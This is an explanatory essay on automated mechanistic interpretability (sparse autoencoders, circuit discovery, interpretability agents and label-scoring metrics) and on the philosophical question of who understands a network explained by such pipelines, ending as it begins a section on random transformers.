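# Who understands a neural network when automated pipelines explain it

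## How networks came to be explained by automated pipelines

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. At first, people formed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote up the findings themselves. Since 2023, language models have written explanations of other networks in bulk, and algorithms and agents have taken over much of the experimenting. The output now runs to millions of short descriptions, far more than any person could read, so it is no longer obvious who understands a network explained this way, or whether anyone does. The question matters in practice because many researchers hope that knowledge of a model's inner workings will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of the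 field.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that govern its computation, and nobody writes the rules by hand. For each input, the network also computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component takes input from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can isolate any one component's contribution.

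Researchers often look for features in a network because they have found that many neurons, each a single number among the activations, respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. It may be a neuron or a direction that runs across many neurons. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activity predict a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour concerning that concept. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce a particular behaviour, and a label is a short description in words of what a feature or component responds to or does.

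The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It encodes a vector of activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from that list, so that $h \approx Dz$. Each column of the matrix $D$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the matching entry of $z$ gives the strength of that feature on the present input. Training minimises $\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second keeps most features inactive. The objective does not measure meaning, so the features are numbered but unlabelled, and a person or a program must then work out what each one represents.

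A feature that is active whenever a concept appears may still have no effect on how the model responds to it. To test the feature's causal role, researchers change it and observe the model's output. In activation patching, they run the network on one prompt, overwrite the output of one component with the value it had on a different prompt, and compare the predictions. In a knockout, they replace the component's output with zero or an average. Both experiments answer a what-if question about how the network's behaviour would change if a given input or internal component were different.

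### A circuit found by hand

In 2022 five researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers called this task indirect object identification (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). They chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

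The researchers first wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They then measured the gap between the logits, or raw scores, that the model gives to the two names. The gap averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them. They also built a second set of sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the answer.

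The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces only what one head sends along a chosen route with what it would have sent for a sentence of unrelated names. A few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. They designed a test of copying, and the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of samples for these heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers named the group Name Mover Heads. They then repeated the process one step further back and found heads that shift the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name and, before those, heads that detect the repetition.

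To check that they had found every Name Mover Head, the researchers knocked out all the known ones at once. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had not previously played this role took over. The final account covers 26 heads in seven classes, including some that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer.

By itself the circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's performance, but a deliberate search found sets of components whose removal left the circuit and the model performing very differently. The researchers' account held that the model relies on spotting the repeated name, so they predicted that a sentence repeating both names would confuse it. On such sentences the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent on the ordinary ones. They admitted that they could not explain why some of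 the heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute. Their understanding was partial, but it was clear who had it, because the people who published the explanation had also chosen the experiments and interpreted the results.

### Labels written by a model

Labelling was the first stage that researchers handed to a language model on a large scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activations on them and had it write a short label. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the label alone, and the researchers scored the label by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. They released labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that people still wrote better ones.

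Such a label also explains much less than the account of a Name Mover Head does. It describes the text on which a neuron is active, but not what that activity does next in the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It would get the same label whether it was preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences.

Bills and colleagues still found interesting neurons by hand, but their main product was a procedure for explaining neurons automatically. According to the paper's list of contributions, one author had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, another devised the scoring, and two more ran the many experiments that settled the wording of the prompts.

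Sparse autoencoders then raised the number of items to explain from hundreds of thousands to millions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open, three-step pipeline for explaining these features. First, a program records where each feature is active over ten million tokens of text. Next, an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a label. Finally, a scorer model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI, the group behind the pipeline, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with a Llama model, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods.

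Small design choices in such a pipeline affect every label it produces. Paulo and colleagues found that labels are crisp but too narrow when the explainer model sees only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and can be too broad to mean much when it sees passages spread evenly across all activation strengths. They also found a feature that had no simple description in terms of input, but made the model produce words associated with reputation. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, argued that labels in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent and still need people to relabel them, and proposed a structured notation instead.

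### Finding the circuit by algorithm

A million labelled features do not yet make a circuit, because a circuit also needs connections. Arthur Conmy, one of the five authors of the 2022 analysis, went on to lead an attempt to automate the search for them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, first wrote down the workflow that they saw in earlier hand analyses. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success; they decide how finely to divide the network; and they patch again and again to strip away whatever the behaviour does not need. The algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) takes over the patching:

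1. A researcher supplies the network as a graph $G$ of components and connections, prompts that show the behaviour, matching prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$.
2. The algorithm takes the whole graph as its first candidate circuit $H$ and orders the components from the output back to the input.
3. At each component it picks one incoming connection and overwrites the signal there with the signal from the matching prompt.
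4. It measures how far the candidate's predictions now lie from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $D_{KL}(G \Vert H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G \Vert H) < \tau$, the connection hardly matters and the algorithm deletes it for good. Otherwise the connection stays.
5. It does the same for the remaining connections, one component after another, and returns what is left.

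In one test, ACDC analyzed how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of some 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On indirect object identification, it tended to miss the heads that push against the correct answer, because a component that lowers success at the task looks like one to delete when success is the measure. Conmy and colleagues also found that the results were sensitive to the choice of measure and of matching prompts, and they warned that the hand-made circuits they used as a benchmark were themselves incomplete.

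What ACDC returns, moreover, is a wiring diagram without names. People still had to find out what each part was for.

### Tracing features through a replacement model

ACDC's best-known results concern whole attention heads and MLPs, which are coarse units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic joined the two lines of work and traced circuits made of features. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the outputs of a model's MLPs using sparse features, and then replaced the MLPs with it. The resulting replacement model is easier to read than the original but imitates it imperfectly. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the cases.

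To study a single prompt, researchers add the remaining error back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. The outputs then match the original network's exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. A program computes all these effects and draws them as an attribution graph. It then prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

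From here on, people did the interpreting. In one case the model had to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, and the researchers merged them into one node because only the initial D mattered for this prompt. They tried to automate such grouping but found no adequate method. They sometimes started from machine-written labels, but generally found human ones more reliable. The diagram that readers see is therefore partly the result of editorial choices, since the researchers chose groups according to which claim about the mechanism they wanted to illustrate.

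The researchers tested the diagrams by intervening on the model, because identical outputs do not guarantee identical mechanisms. When they suppressed the features for a final 6 as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, and they cautioned against reading too much into the arithmetic. The method also does not explain why the attention heads attend where they do, the same gap that Wang and colleagues had reported. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let anyone generate such graphs for popular models with public weights and explore them in a browser.

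### Agents that choose their own experiments

In all these pipelines, a person decided in advance which experiment to run. In 2023, OpenAI described a longer-term goal of having models form, test and revise hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would. Interpretability agents, which are explainer models that also choose and run their own experiments, are an attempt to reach this goal.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an automated pipeline on several tasks, including indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which allows a fairly direct comparison with the 2022 hand analysis by Wang and colleagues. A researcher specifies the task and lists the heads in the circuit. For each head separately, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 examines the results so far, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments,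 for which it can write new sentences and patch activations. Across all tasks, it needed an average of 4.5 such rounds per component. Claude then sorts the heads into groups and describes each group. The results looked competitive with the experts' explanations until the team examined the comparison itself. The grouping step runs no experiments and works from the finished description of each head and a short summary of the evidence. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, studied the heads in relation to one another from the start, and made their most surprising finding, the backup heads, by knocking out several heads at once.

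In that system, people still supply the circuit. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system, InterpAgent, that also automates the search for features to explain. A user types a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". One agent assembles groups of prompts, records the activations and runs statistical tests for features that are more active in one group than in the others. A language model then screens the candidates and discards at least 96 per cent of them. A second agent considers several rival hypotheses about a surviving feature. For each hypothesis, it writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises any hypothesis that fails. If two quite different hypotheses do equally well, it reports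 both.

The agent's tests showed that one feature responded mainly to informal French, although its machine-written label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. With the strongest explainer models, a revised label scored higher than the original for roughly 80 per cent of features, but on the same seven measures that had guided the revisions. The system logs every prompt, score and intervention, so a user could retrace the whole investigation, though the procedure doesn't require anyone to do so.

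The table sets the hand analysis of 2022 beside the pipelines of 2026. No single system covers the whole right-hand column.

| Stage | Indirect object identification, 2022 | Automated pipelines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The authors | A person, by naming a task or typing a request |
| Writing the prompts | The authors, with 15 templates | A person supplies a starting set, or an agent writes one; agents add test prompts |
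| Choosing the units of analysis | The authors, who chose attention heads | People, who choose heads or train a sparse autoencoder or transcoder |
| Finding the components | The authors, by path patching back from the output | Algorithms such as ACDC, attribution graphs, or an agent's statistical search |
| Forming hypotheses and choosing experiments | The authors | An agent |
| Labelling each component | The authors | An explainer model or agent |
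| Grouping components | The authors, in seven classes | A language model working from written descriptions, in the system of Haklay and colleagues |
| Checking the explanation | The authors, with three criteria and a predicted weakness | Scoring programs and models, with people checking samples where they follow the advice of Barez and colleagues |
| Deciding what follows | The authors | People |

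People still handle the beginning and end of the process, but the middle is now largely automated. Barez and colleagues propose that experts review a random sample of the machine-written explanations, such as 5 per cent, and that humans draw the conclusions. Even then, no human would have read most of the explanations supporting a conclusion.

### Five candidates

Suppose a pipeline of this kind correctly reports that certain attention heads in a model suppress repeated names. Understanding here means grasping how or why something works, and it shows in abilities such as answering what-if questions and explaining and correcting errors. Who understands these heads in that sense?

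An individual might understand the attention heads, such as a researcher who can work out from the report what the model will do when a sentence repeats both names. The understanding might instead belong to a research group in which one member knows the transcoder, another the scoring and a third the agent's instructions, but none could give the whole account alone. It might belong to a person with tools, who can predict what the model will do only with the attribution graph open. It might also belong to the explaining model, since that model chose the experiments and wrote the explanation. Or perhaps no person, group or machine has the understanding that the explanation seems to express, even though the label is accurate and the log is complete.

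## What it takes to understand a network, and whether a report can supply it

A person who reads in a pipeline's report that certain attention heads suppress repeated names, and believes it for good reasons, knows a fact about the model. Understanding the heads seems to take more. Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard that shows the difference. Faulty wiring burns down a house, and the owner tells his young son the cause. The son believes him and so knows that faulty wiring caused the fire. But he has no idea how wiring could do that, so he does not understand why his house burned down.

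Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that the case separates knowing why from understanding why. Someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say "I don't really know why it burned down", and ordinary speech does not keep the two apart. Hazlett may be right about how people use the words, but the boy still lacks something his father has, and a theory of understanding has to identify it.

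### Knowing, predicting and feeling sure

One answer is that the father can draw what-if inferences. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to infer correctly what would have happened if things had been different, and which changes would bring about a desired result. Understanding comes in degrees, because a person who gets more of these inferences right, or draws them more precisely, understands more.

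A person can predict a network's behavior well without understanding the network. Suppose an engineer records which of 10,000 prompts a chatbot refuses and fits a statistical model to the list. The engineer may then predict the next refusal very accurately, but cannot work out what would happen if somebody removed a feature from the network, because the list covers only the network as it is. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski similarly argue that scientific models that capture the main regularities in a body of data are good for prediction but may explain little.

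The feeling of understanding is a poor guide too, since people often overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding is. Hazlett treats the feeling as an after-effect of understanding. When a driver whose car lurches out of the driveway realises that the parking brake is still on, the "a-ha" comes from having understood. But a clear label can produce the same feeling in someone who has understood nothing. The label on Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's informal-French feature, for example, is clear but misleading.

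Philosophers disagree about how true an explanation has to be. *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti 2019) distinguishes understanding a theory from using it to understand the world. A historian can understand Ptolemy's epicycles without believing in them. Similarly, a reader who mastered an incorrect circuit report would understand the report but not the network. But an explanation need not be true in every detail to be useful. Catherine Elgin's example, which Malfatti discusses, is the ideal gas, whose molecules have no size and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet the model helps people see how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. The replacement models behind attribution graphs are also inexact, but what-if inferences from them can still be right wherever the approximation holds.

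### Grasp or ability

Many philosophers describe understanding as something that happens in the mind, which they call grasping or seeing, a view Toon surveys in *Where is the understanding?*. Wayne Riggs, for example, holds that a person who understands a subject believes true statements about it and also sees how things fit together. A mathematics pupil may believe, on the teacher's word, that each line of a proof follows from the one before without seeing why. Stephen Grimm admits that "grasping" and "seeing" remain largely metaphors. He unpacks them as the abilities to apply a principle to the world and to anticipate how a change in one variable changes the others.

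Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, argues that an account of understanding should put abilities before mental states, and proposes that "S understands X" corresponds to "S possesses sufficient abilities appropriate to X". Nobody can look into another person's mind, so if understanding were a private mental event, only Euclid could have known whether Euclid understood geometry. It is also hard to say which mental event would count as understanding why the square root of 2 is irrational without mentioning what it enables a person to do. If an extremely competent person turned out to have unusual mental states, people would sooner widen their idea of the right mental state than deny that the person understood.

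A student who memorises the answer to an exam question may get it right without understanding a word of it. The plural in "abilities" accounts for this case. For Delarivière, the student's ability is simply too narrow, and there is no need to suppose that real understanding is something hidden behind the answer. The ability fails as soon as the examiner rephrases the question, asks for an analogy or changes one of the facts. If a student could cope with all of that, it would be hard to say what was still missing.

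Alison Hills gives a more exact list in *Understanding Why*. Let *q* be the reason why *p*. On her account, which Boyd reproduces, someone who understands why *p* can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. infer from *q* that *p* is true, or at least probable;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, from a slightly different *q′* to a slightly different *p′*;
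5. start from *p* and give *q* as its explanation;
6. do the same in the similar case, from *p′* to *q′*.

Hazlett objects that the abilities on lists like this are consequences of understanding, not what it consists of. People can predict what a climate policy would do because they understand why the climate is changing. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that the abilities are part of understanding but argues that they are the same ones people use in ordinary factual knowledge, not a special kind of know-how. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that practical understanding requires more than ability. It requires skills that someone has learned, can control and is responsible for having. Most people can see what is in front of them, which is no achievement, but a radiologist has had to learn to see tumours in an X-ray. Stuart concludes that no current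 or near-future algorithm has practical understanding.

Whether abilities constitute understanding makes little practical difference when judging people, because even those who deny that they do use abilities as evidence of understanding. The dispute matters much more for the explaining model, which might have all the abilities but lack whatever is supposed to underlie them.

### A four-part test

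Together these accounts yield a test that can apply to a person, a group or a machine. A candidate understands a circuit to the extent that it can:

1. answer new what-if questions, meaning ones that the report does not already answer;
2. explain the circuit in other words, chosen to suit the listener;
3. notice an error in the explanation and correct it;
4. carry the explanation to a new case.

The abilities to explain something in other words and to apply an explanation to a new case come from Hills. Answering what-if questions comes from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, and correcting errors comes from Delarivière, who mentions the ability to change course after a setback. The list omits Hills's first ability, following an explanation, because it is too easy, since a reader can follow a whole report and still be unable to do anything with it.

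Any one part of the test is easy to pass without understanding the network. A good editor can reword a text about an unfamiliar subject, and the engineer with the list of refusals can answer plenty of what-if questions about prompts. Passing all four parts without understanding is much harder. The test has no natural pass mark, because which abilities are "sufficient" depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs answers to different what-if questions than someone writing a paper about it.

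### Three features and two readers

Take an invented chatbot that refuses some questions about medicines. A pipeline finds a circuit of three features and labels them "questions about doses", "the user is a nurse or doctor" and "declining to answer". Call their activations $d$, $n$ and $r$. According to the report,

$$r = \max(0,\; d - n),$$

and the chatbot refuses whenever $r$ is above 0.5. An ordinary question about a dose gives $d = 1$ and $n = 0$, so $r = 1$ and the chatbot refuses. If the user claims to be a nurse, $n$ rises to 0.8, $r$ falls to 0.2 and the chatbot answers.

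Daniel has read the labels and believes the chatbot refuses questions about doses unless a nurse or doctor is asking. He has good reason to trust the pipeline. Ruth has read the same report and has worked with the formula until she can use it.

A colleague asks them what would happen if a nurse asked about an unusually dangerous drug that pushed $d$ up to 2. Daniel predicts that the network would answer, because it answers nurses. Ruth subtracts 0.8 from 2 and predicts a refusal. When a hospital manager asks how the circuit works, Daniel repeats the labels. Ruth compares it to a pair of scales. The question puts a weight on one side and the profession a counterweight on the other, and a heavy enough question still tips the balance.

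Then a user writes, "My nurse is on holiday. How many of these tablets can I take?" and the chatbot answers. This user is not a nurse, so if the label were right, $n$ would be 0 and the chatbot would have refused. Daniel thinks the answer was due to chance, but Ruth suspects the label is wrong. She tries a dozen sentences in which patients mention their nurses, finds $n$ close to 0.8 every time, and changes the label to "mentions of nurses and doctors".

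Ruth also notices that the nurse feature acts directly on the refusal feature and does not affect the dose feature. If the chatbot uses the same refusal feature for questions about picking locks, mentioning a nurse should weaken those refusals too. The report covers only doses, so Ruth would need an experiment to check this, but she knows which one to run. Daniel has learned nothing from the report that would lead him to connect nurses with locks.

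Daniel was not careless to believe the report, which was mostly accurate and came from a source he had reason to trust. His summary works for everyday questions. His position is also normal, and Ruth shares it for nearly all the other features the pipeline has labelled.

### Relying on what others know

Philosophers call this position epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on good grounds that the believer lacks but someone or something else has. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described its structure as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that *p*. B's reasons concern A's competence and A's inquiry, and they do not strengthen the case for *p* itself. A chain of such appeals is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence for *p*.

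Hardwig argues that a person can rationally hold a belief that rests on someone else's reasons, even if that person could never have carried out the inquiry and cannot follow the reasons. Otherwise, many beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the problem would get worse as the society learned more. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that Hardwig returned to the point in 1991 and 1994, each time observing that he believed many things for which he had no evidence.

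Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated the 47 it was looking for. One regional group spent around 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require.

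Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C relies on A for *m* and infers *o*. D relies on B for *n* and on C for *o*, and infers *p*. E relies on D. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*. If D or E still knows *p*, a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can say instead that the community of the five knows *p*, although no single member does. A philosopher could avoid both conclusions by denying that such teamwork produces knowledge, but Hardwig finds that option unattractive.

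If vicarious knowledge is possible, Daniel can know why the chatbot refuses without understanding it. If the community is the knower, knowledge can stay tied to understanding, as it traditionally has been, but the community must then do the understanding. Delarivière and others have tested this idea of collective understanding with thought experiments about groups.

An automated pipeline doesn't fit Hardwig's chain well, because the chain ends with A, a person who has examined the evidence. If an interpretability agent takes A's place, the chain may end with only a log that no person has read. Whether that is an acceptable end depends on whether an agent can have evidence in the relevant sense, or whether a record that people could consult is enough.

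### Whether telling can pass on understanding

A report that gives Daniel knowledge may not give him Ruth's understanding. Most philosophers agree that people can gain knowledge from testimony, meaning what others tell them, but Linda Zagzebski and Hills deny that testimony passes on understanding in the same way. A good teacher can create the conditions in which a pupil will probably understand, but the pupil still has to do the thinking. Malfatti compares this to learning to take penalty kicks. A coach can explain and demonstrate, and the player can believe every word, but the player learns to score only by practicing.

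Boyd replies that some understanding takes no more work than following a sentence. Anyone who hears that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square understands how to play. How easy it is to understand something also depends on the hearer. An experienced boxer may need to hear only that a left-handed opponent is like a right-handed one, except that you counter the left, while a novice would have to practise. The boxer already grasps how the parts of a fight relate and only has to add a new piece of information.

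On this view, a single sentence might be enough for Daniel. If he has worked on circuits for years, Ruth could tell him that the nurse feature lowers refusal itself, whatever the topic, and he could work out the case of the locks on his own. The hospital manager would learn much less from the same sentence. Boyd accepts that people may not be able to pass on difficult understanding this way, especially of a whole subject such as quantum mechanics, which is difficult partly because there is so much material. A circuit of three features is small enough to explain in a conversation, but a network with a million labelled features is much more like quantum mechanics in the amount there is to understand.

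Hazlett attacks the pessimists more broadly. Gaining knowledge from testimony takes work too, because the hearer must have the right concepts, interpret the speaker and judge whether the speaker is credible. People can also acquire some abilities without practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks to test how well done meat is by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb, which feels firmer as they bring more fingers to the thumb. Cooks can do this the first time they try. Hazlett's most relevant point here is the distinction between explaining and telling. Someone who explains uses comparisons and analogies, takes questions, and may ask some in return.

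By that standard, a label tells readers something without explaining it. Every reader gets the same few words and can't ask questions about them, so a label will mostly produce understanding in readers who already have nearly everything they need. An agent that can discuss its findings with a user comes closer to explaining.

Even then the explanation may fail. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer has $N_R$ concepts, and the listener shares $N_K$ of them. The explainer must find a shared concept and build a path from it to the new idea. If all of the explainer's concepts connect to one another, the expected number of attempts is

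$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}.$$

If the explainer and listener share nine of 1,000 concepts, the explainer needs 100 attempts on average to find a connection, compared with ten if they share 99. Each failed attempt also lowers the explainer's estimate of how much they share, so two honest and willing parties can rationally give up before they find the connection. The model is optimistic in that its listener accepts any path the explainer finds, however long.

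A listener who gives up can still trust the explainer. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for understanding, because people who have not connected information with what they already know cannot independently apply it, adapt it or pass it on effectively, and that description fits Daniel.

### When the testifier is a model

Malfatti describes a science teacher, Lilith, who denies that people are warming the climate but considers it her duty to teach the view of most scientists. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, masters the theory and answers her pupils' questions well. The pupils assume, as listeners normally do, that she believes what she says, and so they believe it too. Malfatti concludes that they come to understand climate change, while Lilith understands only the theory of it.

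If Malfatti is right, an explainer model might help its readers understand a network even if the model has no beliefs about that network. But Lilith understands the theory she teaches, and the scientists behind her have the evidence for it, while a pipeline may lack both advantages. Jennifer Lackey describes a similar case, in which a creationist teacher gives sound lessons on evolution, and critics of that case insist that somebody in the chain of communication must have the knowledge. A model that explains photosynthesis to a pupil is in Lilith's position, because biologists have already worked out photosynthesis. When a model labels a feature that no person has examined, there may be nobody earlier in the chain who knows anything about it.

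The reader also loses some of the usual ways of judging a speaker. Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert's opinion if the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. Human experts are also accountable for what they assert. Colleagues can demand their reasons, and a researcher caught committing fraud may lose their career. A language model can produce reasons on request, but it has no career to lose, and a new run of the same model need not agree with the last one. In practice, holding a model accountable means holding people accountable, such as those who built the pipeline or published its labels. Truong and colleagues add that language models can generate convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who come to trust a model because of them may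 ask it for fewer explanations later.

Records can partly make up for this. Hardwig's B needs good reasons to believe that A carried out the necessary inquiry, and an agent's log can provide better evidence of that than most human experts do. But the log does not settle whether the agent drew the right conclusion from its experiments. Ruth could check that for one circuit, because she knew what the label implied and recognised a sentence that contradicted it. For features she has never examined, her reasons for believing a label are only as good as the pipeline's record of getting labels right.

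## What checks on machine-made explanations show

Nearly all the scores researchers use to evaluate a pipeline assume that if a label is right, a reader who has seen only the label should be able to predict when the feature will be active. That reader is usually another language model, called the scorer.

### How a label gets its score

OpenAI's 2023 method, simulation, has three steps:

1. A program records the feature's real activation on every token of some test passages.
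2. The scorer receives the label and the passages, without the activations, and predicts an activation for every token.
3. The program computes the correlation between the two lists.

If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ their averages, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

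It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues introduced two simpler tasks. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature. EleutherAI's version takes five activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range and twenty random passages that don't activate it, and shows the scorer five at a time. In fuzzing, a program marks words in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the right words are marked. Given a label about the tight end position in American football, the scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that the newer pipeline cuts costs by a factor of about 150, partly because it uses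 open models.

The invented chatbot that refuses questions about medicines shows how the arithmetic works. The pipeline labelled one of its features "the user is a nurse or doctor", but the feature responded to any mention of nurses or doctors. Suppose a scorer tests this label on six passages, with one activation per passage for simplicity.

| Passage | Real activation | Predicted from the label |
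|---|---|---|
| "I'm a nurse. What is the usual dose?" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "As a doctor, I need the maximum dose." | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "My nurse is on holiday. How many can I take?" | 0.8 | 0 |
| "How many tablets come in a packet?" | 0 | 0 |
| "How do I pick a lock?" | 0 | 0 |
| "Write a poem about rain." | 0 | 0 |

The numerator is 0.64 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.853} \approx 0.905$, so the correlation is about 0.71. In a detection test, the scorer would get five of the six passages right, or 83 per cent. Ruth's corrected label, "mentions of nurses and doctors", would score 1 on both tests.

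A label's score depends on the test passages as well as on the label. If we replace the third passage with another message from a nurse, the faulty label also scores 1 on both tests, and nobody could tell the two labels apart by their scores. Patients who mention their nurses are rare in ordinary text, so a random sample might easily contain none.

Detection and simulation also cover only one kind of what-if question, whether the feature would be active on a given passage. That is a narrow part of the first ability in the four-part test. Neither method tests what would happen if somebody switched the feature off, or whether anyone can correct the label or apply it to a new case. A high score therefore gives Daniel better reason to believe a label, but not Ruth's understanding of the circuit.

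### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The early scores were poor. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, reports that only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in that project were interpretable by the most generous measure. OpenAI could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for counterexamples and having it revise its labels, or by using a more capable explainer model.

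*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the labels that GPT-4 had scored as most reliable for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The observational test checked whether a neuron is active on all the texts that refer to the concept in its label, and on no others. The interventional test checked whether the neuron causally carries that concept in the network's computation. Even these labels had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

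Recent scores can be much higher, but they vary with the network. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 neurons and then used each label to sort 20 unseen passages, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6 per cent correctly for a network built to use few neurons at a time, and 60.5 per cent for an ordinary dense network that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

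People have also done the scorer's job. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search model, five medical experts read labels and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages and correlated with the real activations at 0.81. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result is evidence about the pipeline's best labels and only weak evidence about typical ones.

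Models that score labels seem to interpret them much as people do. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as human annotators 97.3 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74, and GPT-5 ranked the features similarly. This supports using a model in place of a human reader, though the explainer and the scorer may still make the same mistakes.

The methods used to score explanations also have faults. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in label scores to choices in the pipeline, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the data used for scoring. Other measures of sparse autoencoders have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard suite of tests, partly by repeating them on the same autoencoder with new random seeds, and advised researchers to stop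 using two of its metrics.

### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a language model's weights are random and it cannot predict text. A pipeline that finds meaningful features in a trained network should presumably find far fewer in an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

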